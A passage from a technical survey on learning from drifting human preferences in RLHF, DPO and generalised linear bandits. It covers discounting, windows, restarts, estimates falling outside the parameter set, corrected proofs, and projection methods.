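Learners that update by small gradient steps face the same trade-off, with the step size η in place of 1 − γ. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) bound the squared distance to a moving optimum by the sum of three terms. The first depends on the learner's initial distance from the optimum and decays over time. The noise term is proportional to η, and the drift term is proportional to 1/η². The sum of the noise and drift terms, they write, "cannot be made arbitrarily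 small by tuning η". The best η grows with the two-thirds power of the drift per step, as 1 − γ does here. If drift is large enough compared with noise, the best step size is the same as it would be without noise.

Such learners can lag behind the optimum even without noise. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (2020) considers exact gradients and an optimum that moves by at most a fixed distance per step. For any first-order method, some sequence of problems keeps it at least (√κ − 1)/2 times that distance behind the optimum, where κ measures how much more steeply the function curves in some directions than in others. At κ = 100, this lag is at least 4.5 times the distance.

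### Windows and restarts

A sliding window gives the latest w steps equal weight and drops the rest. With one vote per step, its effective sample size is w and the mean age of its data is (w + 1)/2. Both equal the values for discounting when w = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Under steady drift, a window of about 43 steps therefore has the same error, to first order, as discounting with γ = 0.954.

Ten votes after a jump, 77% of the window still predates the jump, compared with 62% of the discounted weight. Discounting reacts faster at first, but after 43 votes the window contains no old data, while votes from before the jump still make up 13% of the weight in the discounted fit.

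A window is therefore ideal when preferences changed once and the date is known. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, the parameter stops moving at step 67 of 100, and the best window is 33 steps wide. That window contains only data generated by the current parameter, so its tracking error is zero. Knowing the date also helps in choosing the discount factor γ. For one of their language-model datasets, they set γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp), where t_cp is the step at which they switched the preferences. For a switch at step 51, this gives γ = 0.906, and comparisons from before the switch get less than 1% of the weight of the newest. Developers who collect real preferences do not usually know t_cp.

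With restarts, the learner discards everything at fixed intervals and begins again, so its error depends on where T falls in the cycle. If it restarts every 86 steps in the steady-drift example, the root-mean-square error is about 0.63 when ten votes have come in since the restart, 0.38 halfway through the cycle and 0.49 at the end. For a single offline fit, restarting amounts to using a window that begins at the last restart date.

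For linear models, Zhao and colleagues favour restarts because they are simple. A restarting learner keeps only running totals, while a window has to store its w latest observations so that it can subtract the oldest. Restarts, windows and discounting all have the same guarantee up to constants and logarithms. Discounting can also use running totals. The version by Russac and colleagues needed two matrices, but Wang and colleagues later showed that one is enough. They also argue that gradual weighting suits the gradual changes common in practice. The savings from running totals matter less for preference data, because an exact logistic fit cannot be computed from such totals and must return to the stored comparisons.

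### Would more data help?

More comparisons per step help. With 100 votes per step instead of one, the noise standard deviation at γ = 0.954 falls from 0.31 to 0.03. The lag stays at 0.22, so the total error is still 0.22. But with so little noise, the learner can use a shorter memory, and lowering γ to 0.80 reduces the total error to 0.08. With unlimited votes at every step, it could use only the latest step and would lag by 0.01, a single step of drift. But if the parameter jumps by B after the last vote, the error is B however many votes there are.

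Without discounting, extending the record from the last 100 steps to the last 200 lowers the noise from 0.20 to 0.14 but raises the lag from 0.5 to 1.0. With γ = 0.954, votes from more than 100 steps back carry less than 1% of the weight, so adding more of them has almost no effect. Son and colleagues assume that the number of comparisons per step stays between two fixed limits, so in their theory n can keep growing only if the record gets longer.

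Old data can show that preferences have moved. Mazzetto and Upfal start with a small sample of the latest observations and keep doubling it. Each time, they compare the latest r observations with the latest 2r, and stop when the two differ by more than sampling noise explains. This gives nearly the best sample size without an estimate of the drift, which they say is often impossible to obtain from one observation per step. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar test and proves that, once it detects drift, adding older samples cannot improve the estimate much. Neither test can detect a change after the last observation.

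A learner could also try to predict the movement instead of lagging behind it. If the parameter rises by 0.01 per step, the learner can fit a straight line to the record and extend it to T, which removes the lag to first order. For a window of the same length, this gives about four times the noise variance, because the learner has to estimate the slope as well as the level. Prediction also relies on an assumption about how preferences move. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi contrast their budget with Kalman filters, which typically assume that the target follows a known type of dynamics. A budget alone doesn't specify the dynamics, so the trend may reverse at the last step, in which case the extended line is further from the truth than the lagging estimate.

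## How does each error carry the estimate outside the set?

Every true parameter lies in Θ, so an exact estimate would too. Label noise alone can push the estimate out, because a run of similar votes makes people look more unanimous than they are. Preference drift alone can also do this, because the estimate can combine parts of several true parameters into one that was not true at any step.

### Labels that all agree

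In the one-pair example with θ* = 2, each rater chooses A with probability 88%. If all ten raters choose A, which happens about 28% of the time (0.881 to the tenth power), the fit without a penalty is infinite. With fifty raters, the probability that all of them choose A drops to 0.2%.

A longer record helps less if the learner discounts older votes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the estimate equals the true value, 2. There is again a 28% chance that the next ten votes all go to A, which would move the estimate to 3.1. If W = 2, this is well outside Θ, even if the record contains thousands of votes.

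With several features, whether the fit is finite depends on the geometry of the data. Candès and Sur (2018) review the condition in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* and credit it to Albert and Anderson. Let z be the winner's features minus the loser's. The data are separated if, for some direction b, z·b is positive in at least one comparison and negative in none. Moving θ further along b then makes some recorded choices more probable and none less probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. The data overlap if, for every direction b, z·b is positive in at least one comparison and negative in at least one other, and then a finite fit exists. The condition does not involve the weights, so discounting cannot turn separated data into overlapping data.

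When each response has its own score, as in the basic Bradley–Terry model, overlap depends on which responses have beaten which. Suppose one group of responses has beaten some of the others and never lost to any of them. Raising all the group's scores equally leaves the predictions within the group unchanged and makes its recorded wins more probable, so the group's scores increase without limit. A finite fit therefore requires that, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This condition is stricter than the chain of comparisons that Shah and colleagues require. If A wins nine of ten comparisons with B, and B wins all ten with C, the chain is complete but C's score is minus infinity. A single win for C over A would make all three scores finite.

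Separation also occurs in large samples. Candès and Sur study Gaussian features and let the number of features d grow in proportion to the number of observations n. If the labels are coin flips unrelated to the features, a finite fit almost certainly exists when d/n is below 1/2 and almost certainly does not when d/n is above it. If 90% of the labels are the same regardless of the features, the threshold is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 such observations, a finite fit existed in every trial with fewer than about 960 features and in no trial with more than about 1,120. Correlation between the features does not change the threshold. The threshold approaches zero as the features predict the labels more reliably, so clearer preferences require more comparisons per feature.

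In DPO, an infinite fit means a policy that never produces the losing response. Let h be the gap between the two implicit rewards. With one label, or any number of unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as h increases, so the best fit is an infinite h. The difference between the log-ratios is then infinite for every positive τ, so τ no longer limits how far the policy moves. By comparison, with a true reward gap of 2 and τ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by only 7.4 relative to the reference policy.

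A preference dataset often has one label per pair, so each pair is one-sided, and the data can overlap only through features that several pairs share. Son and colleagues, for example, train a language model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. If a model can fit every training label with a margin that can grow without limit, no finite parameter value minimises its loss.

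In practice training stops while the estimate is still finite, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. With a single label for A, τz = 1, gradient steps of size 1 and a starting value of 0, the estimate passes 2 on the eighth step and reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000. Its distance from Θ depends on when the developer stops training, since the label puts no limit on the estimate.

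### A true parameter near the boundary

Finite fits can also fall outside Θ, most easily when the true parameter is on the boundary. In the one-pair example with W = 2 and θ* = 2, the fit falls outside Θ whenever the observed share for A exceeds 88.1%. The table compares this case with a true parameter of 1.5, counting infinite fits as outside. Almost none of the fits outside Θ fall below the lower boundary, −2.

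| Votes | Chance of leaving Θ, θ* = 2 | Chance of leaving Θ, θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 43% |
| 100 | 46% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 51% | practically 0 |

Collecting more votes keeps the estimate inside Θ when θ* = 1.5, but not when θ* = 2. In a large sample, the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low, and any estimate above 2 is outside Θ. When θ* = 2, the estimate therefore still falls outside about half the time with 10,000 votes, but by a smaller distance than with 100, because its standard deviation drops from about 0.31 to 0.03.

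With many features, the fit can fall outside Θ much more often than this. Suppose Θ has radius 1 and the true parameter θ* has 100 coordinates and length 0.9. Let τ = 1, and let the feature differences have length 1 and point in all directions equally often. With 160,000 comparisons, the standard deviation in each coordinate is about 0.05, which gives an error of length about 0.5 over 100 coordinates. This error is nearly at right angles to θ*, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the fit is about 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. The fit is outside Θ about 73% of the time, although θ* is inside.

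If θ* is on the boundary in this example, the fit is outside the set about 99% of the time. With 16 million comparisons it is still outside 60% of the time, and this share approaches one half only as n grows further. The ball curves away from its tangent plane at θ*, so an error along that plane also moves the fit outside the ball, and with 100 coordinates nearly all of the error is along the plane.

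Faury and colleagues argue from existing error bounds that, even without drift, θ̂ can be about √log t away from Θ in some directions after t rounds. These are upper bounds, so they allow θ̂ to be that far from Θ without showing that it ever is.

### Drift without noise

In one dimension, tracking error alone cannot take the estimate out of Θ. If θ is larger than every past parameter, σ(θ) is larger than every past probability, so every comparison pulls the estimate down. Likewise, if θ is smaller than every past parameter, every comparison pulls it up. The noise-free fit therefore lies between the smallest and largest past parameters, and Θ contains everything between them.

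It also cannot happen in a linear model if the features have the same covariance at every step. The matrices in the formula for θ̄ then cancel, and without a penalty θ̄ is an ordinary weighted average of the past parameters. A ball contains every such average of its points, so θ̄ stays inside it. Averaging tends to pull the fit inwards. In Son and colleagues' simulation, the true parameter always has length 2, but its average over the 100 training steps has length 1.54. For preference data this argument is only approximate, because the logistic curve is not straight.

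The fit can leave Θ when the comparisons change along with the preferences. Let Θ have radius 1, let τ = 1 and θ_ref = 0, and suppose the true parameter moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every comparison has z = (1, 0) before the move and z = (0, 1) after it, so only the first coordinate is observed before the move and only the second after it. Each coordinate equals 1 when it is observed, so the noise-free fit is (1, 1), which has length √2 and lies outside Θ. Discounting again makes no difference, because (1, 1) fits both periods exactly.

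This could happen if a company collected comparisons about programming one year and about medical advice the next. For a pair that differs by 1 in both features, the fit predicts log-odds of 2, or a preference probability of 88%. The true log-odds were 1, or 73%, before and after the move.

With d features, the true parameter can move to each coordinate axis in turn while the comparisons reveal only the current coordinate. The fit is then (1, 1, …, 1), which has length √d. For 100 features, this is ten times the radius of Θ. If every feature vector lies along a coordinate axis and there is no penalty, the fit cannot be longer than √d, because each coordinate follows the one-dimensional rule and cannot exceed 1 in size.

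Nearly parallel features can take the fit much further, even with two coordinates. Suppose the parameter moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Comparisons before the move have z = (1, 0), and those after it have z = (cos 0.1, sin 0.1), which points only about six degrees away. The earlier comparisons have log-odds of 1, so the first coordinate of the fit must be 1. The later ones have log-odds of −cos 0.1, which gives

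cos 0.1 + θ₂ sin 0.1 = −cos 0.1, so θ₂ = −2 cos 0.1/sin 0.1 ≈ −19.9.

The fit is (1, −19.9), with length about 20. A single θ has to fit two almost identical comparisons that went opposite ways, and they differ only by a small amount in the second feature. That feature therefore gets a huge weight, although its true weight was zero throughout. At an angle of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the length would be about 200.

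Son and colleagues' assumptions make examples this extreme less likely but don't rule them out. They assume the prompts always come from the same distribution and the reference policy stays fixed. If the responses come from that policy at every step, the feature covariance is the same throughout, apart from sampling variation. But their condition on coverage over time concerns only the number of comparisons at each step, not the directions those comparisons give information about.

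### The mistake in the early drift proofs

The nearly parallel example also shows why the early proofs for drifting linear models missed this amplification. They use the telescoping sum, in which a matrix M_k multiplies each move. In one dimension M_k is a share of the data, so it is at most 1. The proofs assumed that in higher dimensions M_k likewise never makes a vector longer, and concluded that the tracking error is at most the total distance the parameter has moved. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* traces this mistake to a 2019 paper by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, and finds it in three later papers, including the one by Russac and colleagues on discounting.

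The eigenvalues of M_k do lie between 0 and 1, which would be enough if M_k were symmetric. But M_k is the product of two symmetric matrices, and such a product need not be symmetric. In the nearly parallel example, with one observation in each period and no penalty,

M = [1, 0; −9.97, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Yet it turns the difference between the old and new parameters, (2, 0), into (2, −19.9). The assumed bound allows a tracking error of at most 2, and the real error is 20.

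The original proof needed M to be positive semi-definite, meaning that y·My is never negative. The paper's own counterexample uses the feature vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) with λ = 1, and there y·My is −0.6 for y = (1, 5). This refutes the argument but not its conclusion, because this M does not lengthen any vector. Zhao and colleagues also refute the conclusion, using H observations in two nearly parallel directions, with the first third in one direction and the rest in the other. With λ = 1, M lengthens some vectors by a factor of 5.85 at H = 3,000 and 18.5 at H = 30,000.

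This factor grows like √H, so the correction must also grow with H. With the penalty included, the corrected factor is √(dH/λ) for feature vectors of length at most 1. In this example the bound is loose, at about 77 for H = 3,000. For discounted data, the factor becomes √(d/(λ(1 − γ))). Both factors depend on λ because the penalty limits how much weight the fit can put on a small difference between features.

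The correction weakened the guarantees on dynamic regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with a learner that always knows the current parameter. The original bound grew like P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), where P_T is the distance the parameter moves, and the corrected one grows like P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). For a million rounds and P_T = 1, the corrected bound is about three times as large, ignoring constants. For discounted methods, Wang and colleagues have since reduced the dependence on the number of features, d, from d^(7/8) to d^(3/4), but their bound still grows with T like T^(3/4). They note that a method that detects changes and restarts reaches the original rate if the set of available actions stays fixed.

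The corrected results are upper bounds, so discounting, windows and fixed restarts may lose less reward than these bounds allow. Zhao and colleagues say they do not know whether the gap comes from their analysis or from the algorithm. The other paper contains the same correction, reached independently, and credits Peng Zhao with noticing the mistake first.

Cheung and colleagues kept their original rate by assuming orthogonal feature vectors. This assumption doesn't keep the fit inside Θ, since the example that produced (1, 1) has orthogonal features.

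Faury and colleagues write that under drift θ̂ can be as far from Θ as the total movement of the parameter. But it can be much further when the features are nearly parallel. In the example above, the parameter moves by 2, and θ̂ ends up at a distance of 19 from the unit ball.

### A simulation with noise and drift

Faury and colleagues also observed the estimate leaving Θ when they simulated a rotating parameter. The parameter had two coordinates, and in each round the learner chose from ten new random vectors. Θ was the ball of radius 1, and λ was 1. The true parameter was (0, 1) before the rotation. The paper also gives (0, 1) for the period after the rotation, but the stated variation budget of about 1.5 fits a quarter turn ending at (1, 0). The paper's plot of the fitted parameters shows θ̂ "regularly" outside Θ, but the paper doesn't give a percentage.

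The simulation confirms that the problem occurs in ordinary runs as well as in constructed examples. It is weaker evidence that drift is the cause, because the true parameter always has length 1 and so lies on the boundary, where noise alone puts an unpenalised fit outside the set about half the time. The paper shows no matching plot for a fixed parameter.

The noise was probably substantial. The paper's count of 1,000 parameter changes implies about 3,000 rounds. For that many rounds, the paper's formula for general features gives γ ≈ 0.96, which makes the fit about as noisy as one based on 47 equally weighted votes. If those votes covered both directions equally, the standard deviation in each coordinate would be more than 0.4. The formula for orthogonal features gives γ ≈ 0.996, which is equivalent to about 500 votes and would still leave a standard deviation of about 0.13. In either case,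 the ridge penalty would shrink the fit by less than a tenth.

Drift may still have contributed, because this learner chooses its own data. It tends to choose vectors that point towards its current estimate, so it learns most about (0, 1) early in the run and most about (1, 0) later. This resembles the example in which the fit became (1, 1), although the ten random choices in each round make the separation less complete.

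## Why does it matter if the estimate leaves the set?

One step in the proof of the error bounds relies on the estimate being in Θ. Labels give information about preference probabilities, so the proof first bounds the error in the predicted probabilities. It then divides by the slope of the logistic function to bound the error in θ. This slope has a positive minimum inside Θ but can be arbitrarily close to zero outside it, where a small error in probability can therefore accompany a very large error in θ.

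### From probabilities to parameters

In the one-pair example, θ is the log-odds of A over B, and the mean value theorem gives

σ(θ̂) − σ(θ*) = σ′(ξ)(θ̂ − θ*)

for some ξ between θ̂ and θ*. The slope σ′(u) equals σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). It is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.105 at a reward difference of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

If θ̂ and θ* both lie in Θ, so does ξ, because an interval contains every point between two of its members. The slope at ξ is then at least the curvature constant c, and

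|θ̂ − θ*| ≤ |σ(θ̂) − σ(θ*)|/c.

When the estimate is outside Θ, the inequality can be false, not just unproven. With W = 2, c is 0.105. Suppose θ* = 1.5, so each rater chooses A with probability 82%, and 19 of 20 raters choose A. The fit is 2.94, which is outside Θ. The fitted and true probabilities differ by 0.132, so the inequality would limit the error in θ to 1.26, but the actual error is 1.44. If all 20 raters had chosen A, the limit would be 1.74 and the actual error would be infinite.

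With several features, the same step reads

g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T) = G(θ̂ − θ*_T), where G = (1/n) Σ_i τ² w_i α̂_i z_i z_iᵀ + λcτ²I,

and α̂_i is the average slope between the log-odds that θ̂ and θ*_T predict for comparison i. A ball also contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so if θ̂ is in Θ, every α̂_i is at least c. G is then at least τ²c(Σ̂ + λI), and inverting this matrix produces the factor 1/(τ²c) in the definitions of learning and tracking error. The identity g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T) = S_learn + S_track holds wherever θ̂ is. Only the conversion from these sums to a distance in θ needs Θ. Linear models have no curvature constant, so there the conversion works outside Θ too.

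### How fast the constants grow

Let k be the largest slope, which is 1/4. The ratio k/c measures how far the logistic function departs from a straight line over the range that Θ allows. If u is the largest log-odds in that range,

k/c = (e^u + 2 + e^(−u))/4,

which is 2.4 for u = 2, 14 for u = 4 and 746 for u = 8. When the reference parameter is zero, u = 2τLW, so the ratio grows roughly like e^(2τLW)/4, exponentially in the radius. Faury and colleagues, whose learner picks single vectors of length at most L, give e^(LW) as a lower limit for the ratio. Strictly, this is a lower limit for 1/c, and the ratio is about a quarter as large, but the rate of growth is the same.

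If p is the most lopsided preference that Θ allows, then 1/c = 1/(p(1 − p)). This is about 11 for a set that allows preferences of up to 90%, and about 1,001 for one that allows up to 99.9%.

### The gap in the early proofs

Researchers first treated drifting generalised linear models as a simple extension of the linear case. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, defined c as the smallest slope over Θ, but applied it to an estimate that they recomputed each round without restricting it to Θ. In the 2020 version of their restart method, Zhao and colleagues took the smallest slope over all parameters instead. With this definition, θ̂ no longer needs to lie in Θ, but the smallest slope of the logistic function is then zero, so the bound is infinite.

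Russac, Cappé and Garivier (2020), in *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits*, pointed out both gaps. Their proof avoids the problem by moving the estimate back into Θ before using it. However, the proof covers only abrupt changes, and for their sliding-window method it bounds the estimation error only when the whole window falls after the latest change and there is therefore no tracking error.

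Faury and colleagues then identified the inequality that fails under general drift. The earlier proofs assumed that G is at least c times the data matrix along the segment from θ*_T to θ̂, but part of that segment can lie outside Θ. The analysis of the restart method contained both this mistake and a separate one about the matrix M_k, which already affected linear models. Lee and Oh (2026) note in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* that the later correction of the linear analysis did not include a corrected guarantee for generalised linear models.

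Another option is to define c only over a neighbourhood of the true parameter. Russac and colleagues considered and rejected this. It requires assumptions about how the feature vectors are drawn, and even those may not be enough under drift, because the neighbourhood moves.

### The cost of a larger set

If θ̂ can leave Θ, an obvious remedy is to choose a larger ball that contains θ̂. The conversion step then holds again, but with a smaller c. Faury and colleagues calculate that adding Δ to the radius multiplies k/c by about e^(LΔ) for single vectors. For pairs of responses, the factor is about e^(2τLΔ).

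If the estimate is just outside Θ, enlarging Θ to contain it raises 1/c only slightly. In the example with 100 features, Θ had radius 1 and noise typically gave the fit a length of 1.03. If feature differences have length 1, enlarging the ball to radius 1.03 raises 1/c by 1.4%. In the example with nearly parallel features, the fit had length 20, and enlarging the ball to radius 20 multiplies 1/c by about 95 million.

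A developer also has to choose the radius before seeing the fit, so the ball must be large enough for the worst case. Faury and colleagues mention two distances that the radius might have to allow for. With L and all other constants set to 1, an allowance of √log t for noise multiplies k/c by about 41 after a million rounds. An allowance equal to the total drift multiplies it by about 535 if the parameter moves once around the unit circle. Their bound on lost reward is proportional to k/c and grows like T^(4/5), so the bound on average lost reward per round shrinks like T^(-1/5). Offsetting a factor of 535 therefore takes 535^5, or about 40 trillion, times as many rounds.

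Faury and colleagues' learner adds an exploration bonus to each option's predicted reward, so that it tries options it knows little about. The bonus is proportional to k/c, so a needlessly large ball would not only damage the proof but also make the learner explore far more than the noise justifies.

Enlarging Θ can also push the estimate further out. In the loss that Son and colleagues analyse, the ridge penalty is proportional to c, so enlarging the ball weakens the penalty. Suppose every rater chooses A in the one-pair example, with λ = 0.1 and no discounting. For any number of votes, the penalised fit is then as follows.

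| Radius W | c | k/c | Penalised fit θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 14 | 4.77 |
| 8 | 0.000335 | 746 | 8.20 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 5,507 | 10.0 |

The estimate stays outside Θ until W reaches 10, where k/c is about 2,300 times as large as at W = 2. In general, the fit to unanimous votes is inside Θ only if λWσ(W) is at least 1. A developer could keep the penalty fixed while enlarging Θ, but this would increase the standard bound's term for the penalty's pull towards zero.

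### What an estimate outside the set does in practice

A huge error in θ does not always lead to a bad choice. Suppose τ = 1, the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and the true reward gap is 1.5. The best policy produces A 82% of the time. The table shows the loss in the KL-penalised training objective from using each of four estimates, and the last column shows the loss if preferences have since reversed, so that the true gap is −1.5.

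| Estimate | Policy's chance of A | Loss if the gap is 1.5 | Loss if it is now −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, inside Θ | 38% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 2, on the boundary | 88% | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| 4.6, outside Θ | 99% | 0.16 | 1.63 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.20 | 1.70 |

If preferences have not reversed, the infinite estimate loses less than half as much as the estimate of −0.5, which lies inside Θ but favours the wrong response. The infinite estimate ranks the responses correctly and gives a higher expected reward than the best policy, so its loss comes entirely from moving too far from the reference policy. If preferences have reversed, the estimates outside Θ lose about 40% to 50% more than the one on the boundary, because they make the policy more likely to choose the outdated response.

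With several features, an estimate outside Θ can also imply preferences that raters don't have. In the nearly parallel example, the fit was (1, −19.9), although the second feature had no effect on raters' choices. Raters are evenly split between two responses that differ by 1 in that feature alone, but the fit predicts that the response with more of it wins about once in 450 million comparisons. The fit still reproduces both kinds of comparison in the data exactly, so checking it against the training labels would not reveal the problem.

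### What the bound means for a language model

DPO's implicit reward is τ log(π/π_ref), so a bound on θ limits both how strong a preference the model can predict and how far its probabilities can move from those of the reference policy. If implicit rewards span a range R, the predicted preference probability can be as high as σ(R), whatever τ is, but the log-ratios can span R/τ.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the second limit as a lemma. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective makes each response at most e^(1/τ) times and at least e^(−1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. Such a policy therefore can't rule out any response that the reference policy sometimes gives. The factor e^(1/τ) is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. If the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of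 the time, then at τ = 0.1 the trained model must still give it, on average, at least once in about 2.2 million answers.

Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove that a learner can follow its current best estimate without an exploration bonus. For general preference models, which need not assign a reward to each response, the total loss then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But the bound contains the factor e^(1/τ), so it is still exponential, in 1/τ instead of the reward range. The result also assumes preferences stay fixed.

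A bounded range of rewards is least realistic when one answer is plainly right. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions with a unique correct solution, where nearly every rater should choose the same response. A small Θ can't accurately represent such strong preferences, but a Θ large enough to include them makes 1/c huge.

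### Weakening the exponential factor with fixed preferences

Dividing by c treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the most lopsided one that Θ allows. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid many lopsided ones. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier methods for online preference training instead produced lopsided comparisons by pairing a response from the current model with one from the much weaker reference model. The current model's response nearly always wins, even if it is far from the best, so the learner gains little information from the label.

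Their method holds the opponent fixed for an interval, trains the model against it, and then makes the trained model the next opponent. Each interval improves the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward. After about R_max intervals, where R_max is the largest possible reward gap, the opponent is good enough that comparisons with it are no longer lopsided. The number of comparisons needed grows as R_max^7 instead of exponentially in R_max. Constants aside, R_max^7 is smaller than e^(R_max) only for R_max above about 21, and smaller than e^(2R_max) only above about 6.6, so the improvement matters mainly for extreme preferences.

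The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, that the KL strength is very small and that preferences do not change. An appendix extends it beyond linear preferences. In a separate test with ordinary DPO, Chen and colleagues trained one version of a language model on pairs of responses from its own latest policy and another on pairs that mixed in responses from the initial policy. After three rounds, the first version beat the initial model in 91.2% of comparisons and the second in 89.4%. They report that the second version's rewards barely improved in the last round, but the averages in their table show a large improvement.

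*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee by counting the reward lost on both responses in each comparison. If both are nearly optimal, their rewards are close, so the slope is near 1/4. The learner picks the response that looks best and then an opponent that is promising but uncertain. The slope may be tiny in rounds with large estimation errors, but the proof shows that the number of these rounds grows only logarithmically with T.

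For rewards linear in d features and between −B and B, the bound has a leading term of d√(BT) and an additive term of d²B²/σ′(2B)². Only the additive term is exponential in B, and it hardly grows with T. But with B = 2 and d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, it exceeds the leading term for the first eight billion rounds. The result also requires a fixed reward function and exact solutions to optimisation problems that the paper acknowledges can be demanding.

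### Weakening it under drift

Two recent papers reduce the dependence on c when the parameter drifts. Both use a property of the logistic function called self-concordance, which means that its slope never changes at a rate greater than the slope itself. Moving the log-odds by 1 therefore changes the slope by at most a factor of e. This lets a proof weight each observation based on its own slope, instead of weighting them all by c. Lee and Oh point out that bounded rewards guarantee a version of this property in the models they study, so earlier papers that assumed both did not need to assume self-concordance.

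The table shows the factor that remains in each bound on total lost reward. The numbers in brackets are for a set whose largest log-odds is 8, for which 1/c is 2,983, and they leave out other constants, such as a factor that grows like √W in the analysis by Wang and colleagues.

| Analysis | Gradual drift | Abrupt changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues | 1/c (2,983) | no separate result |
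| Wang and colleagues, general models | c^(−3/4) (404) | no separate result |
| Wang and colleagues, self-concordant models | c^(−1/2) (55) | none |
| Lee and Oh | c^(−1/2) (55) | c^(−1/3) (14) |

The factor disappears only for abrupt changes. Under gradual drift its square root remains, which is still exponential in W but with half the exponent. Both papers set γ using the total drift, which a developer would have to know or estimate. Both methods also still need a parameter inside Θ, so Wang and colleagues project the raw estimate, and Lee and Oh restrict every update to Θ.

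Both papers study generalised linear bandits. If their regret were applied to comparisons, it would measure how often the first response wins rather than the quality of the two responses. For DPO with drifting preferences, the errors that Son and colleagues define keep the full factor 1/c.

A method with a better factor in its bound can still perform worse. Lee and Oh ran simulations with 5,000 rounds, five features and 30 options per round, and averaged them over 20 runs. In one setting, the parameter changed sign halfway through. Wang and colleagues' method for abrupt changes lost more reward there than Lee and Oh's method, even though its bound does not contain c and Lee and Oh's does. Lee and Oh attribute this to the exploration bonus, which grows like c^(−1/2) in Wang and colleagues' method but does not depend on 1/c in their own. They had already reduced the confidence widths of all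 methods to a fifth of their theoretical values, because the original widths led to too much exploration.

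## How can an estimate outside the set be brought back?

A learner can replace the raw estimate θ̂ with a point θ̃ inside Θ instead of enlarging Θ to contain θ̂. Any point of Θ, even the origin, would satisfy the condition on the slope, so θ̃ must also stay close to θ̂ in a sense that preserves the information in the data.

### The nearest point can be the wrong one

The simplest repair is to shrink θ̂ towards the origin until its length is W. In ordinary distance, the result is the point of the ball nearest to θ̂, and it is never farther than θ̂ from the true parameter. But shrinking treats all directions alike, although the data may be much more informative about some than others.

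Suppose Θ is the disc of radius 1, the true parameter is (0.43, 0.9), and the data contain 100 times as much information about the second coordinate as about the first. The fit is (3, 0.9), which is far off in the first coordinate but exact in the second. A data-weighted norm multiplies the squared error in the second coordinate by 100. The table compares the raw fit with the points of Θ nearest to it in ordinary and in data-weighted distance. The last column gives the predicted preference between two responses that differ only in the second feature, by 1. The true value is 71%.

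| Estimate | Ordinary error | Data-weighted error | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fit, (3, 0.9) | 2.57 | 2.57 | 71% |
| Nearest in ordinary distance, (0.96, 0.29) | 0.81 | 6.15 | 57% |
| Nearest in data-weighted distance, (0.51, 0.86) | 0.09 | 0.42 | 70% |

Shrinking corrects the first coordinate but makes the second, which the data had determined well, much less accurate. The data-weighted projection makes nearly all of the correction in the first coordinate.

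### Comparing gradients instead of parameters

In 2010, Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, in *Parametric Bandits*, proposed a projection of this kind for generalised linear bandits with a fixed parameter. It measures closeness through g, the part of the loss gradient that depends on θ:

θ̃ = the θ in Θ that minimises ‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖, with ‖v‖² = v·(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹v.

This norm defines the learning and tracking errors. Since g(θ̂) equals (1/n) Σ_i τ w_i o_i z_i, the projection selects the point of Θ whose predicted labels, summed in the same way, come closest to this sum of the observed labels. In a linear model, g(θ) − g(θ̂) is the data matrix times θ − θ̂, and the projection reduces to the data-weighted one in the table.

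With a single pair of responses, g is an increasing function, so the projection moves any estimate above W down to W. If 19 of 20 raters choose A and W = 2, the estimate drops from 2.94 to 2. If the true value is 1.5, the error falls from 1.44 to 0.5.

Filippi and colleagues call the projection "non-trivial" to compute, so their algorithm projects θ̂ only if it lies outside Θ. The estimate never fell outside Θ in their examples, but it regularly did in the simulation by Faury and colleagues, where the true parameter moves along the boundary of Θ.

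### Why the bound at most doubles

The proof needs only the triangle inequality and the assumption that θ*_T lies in Θ. Going from θ̃ to the truth by way of θ̂ gives

‖g(θ̃) − g(θ*_T)‖ ≤ ‖g(θ̃) − g(θ̂)‖ + ‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T)‖.

The true parameter is one of the candidates in the minimisation. Nobody knows which candidate it is, but the minimiser θ̃ does at least as well, so the first term on the right is no larger than the second. Hence

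‖g(θ̃) − g(θ*_T)‖ ≤ 2‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*_T)‖ = 2‖S_learn + S_track‖.

Now θ̃ and θ*_T both lie in Θ, so the slope is at least the curvature constant c everywhere between them. Dividing by τ²c turns the difference in g into a data-weighted distance between the parameters:

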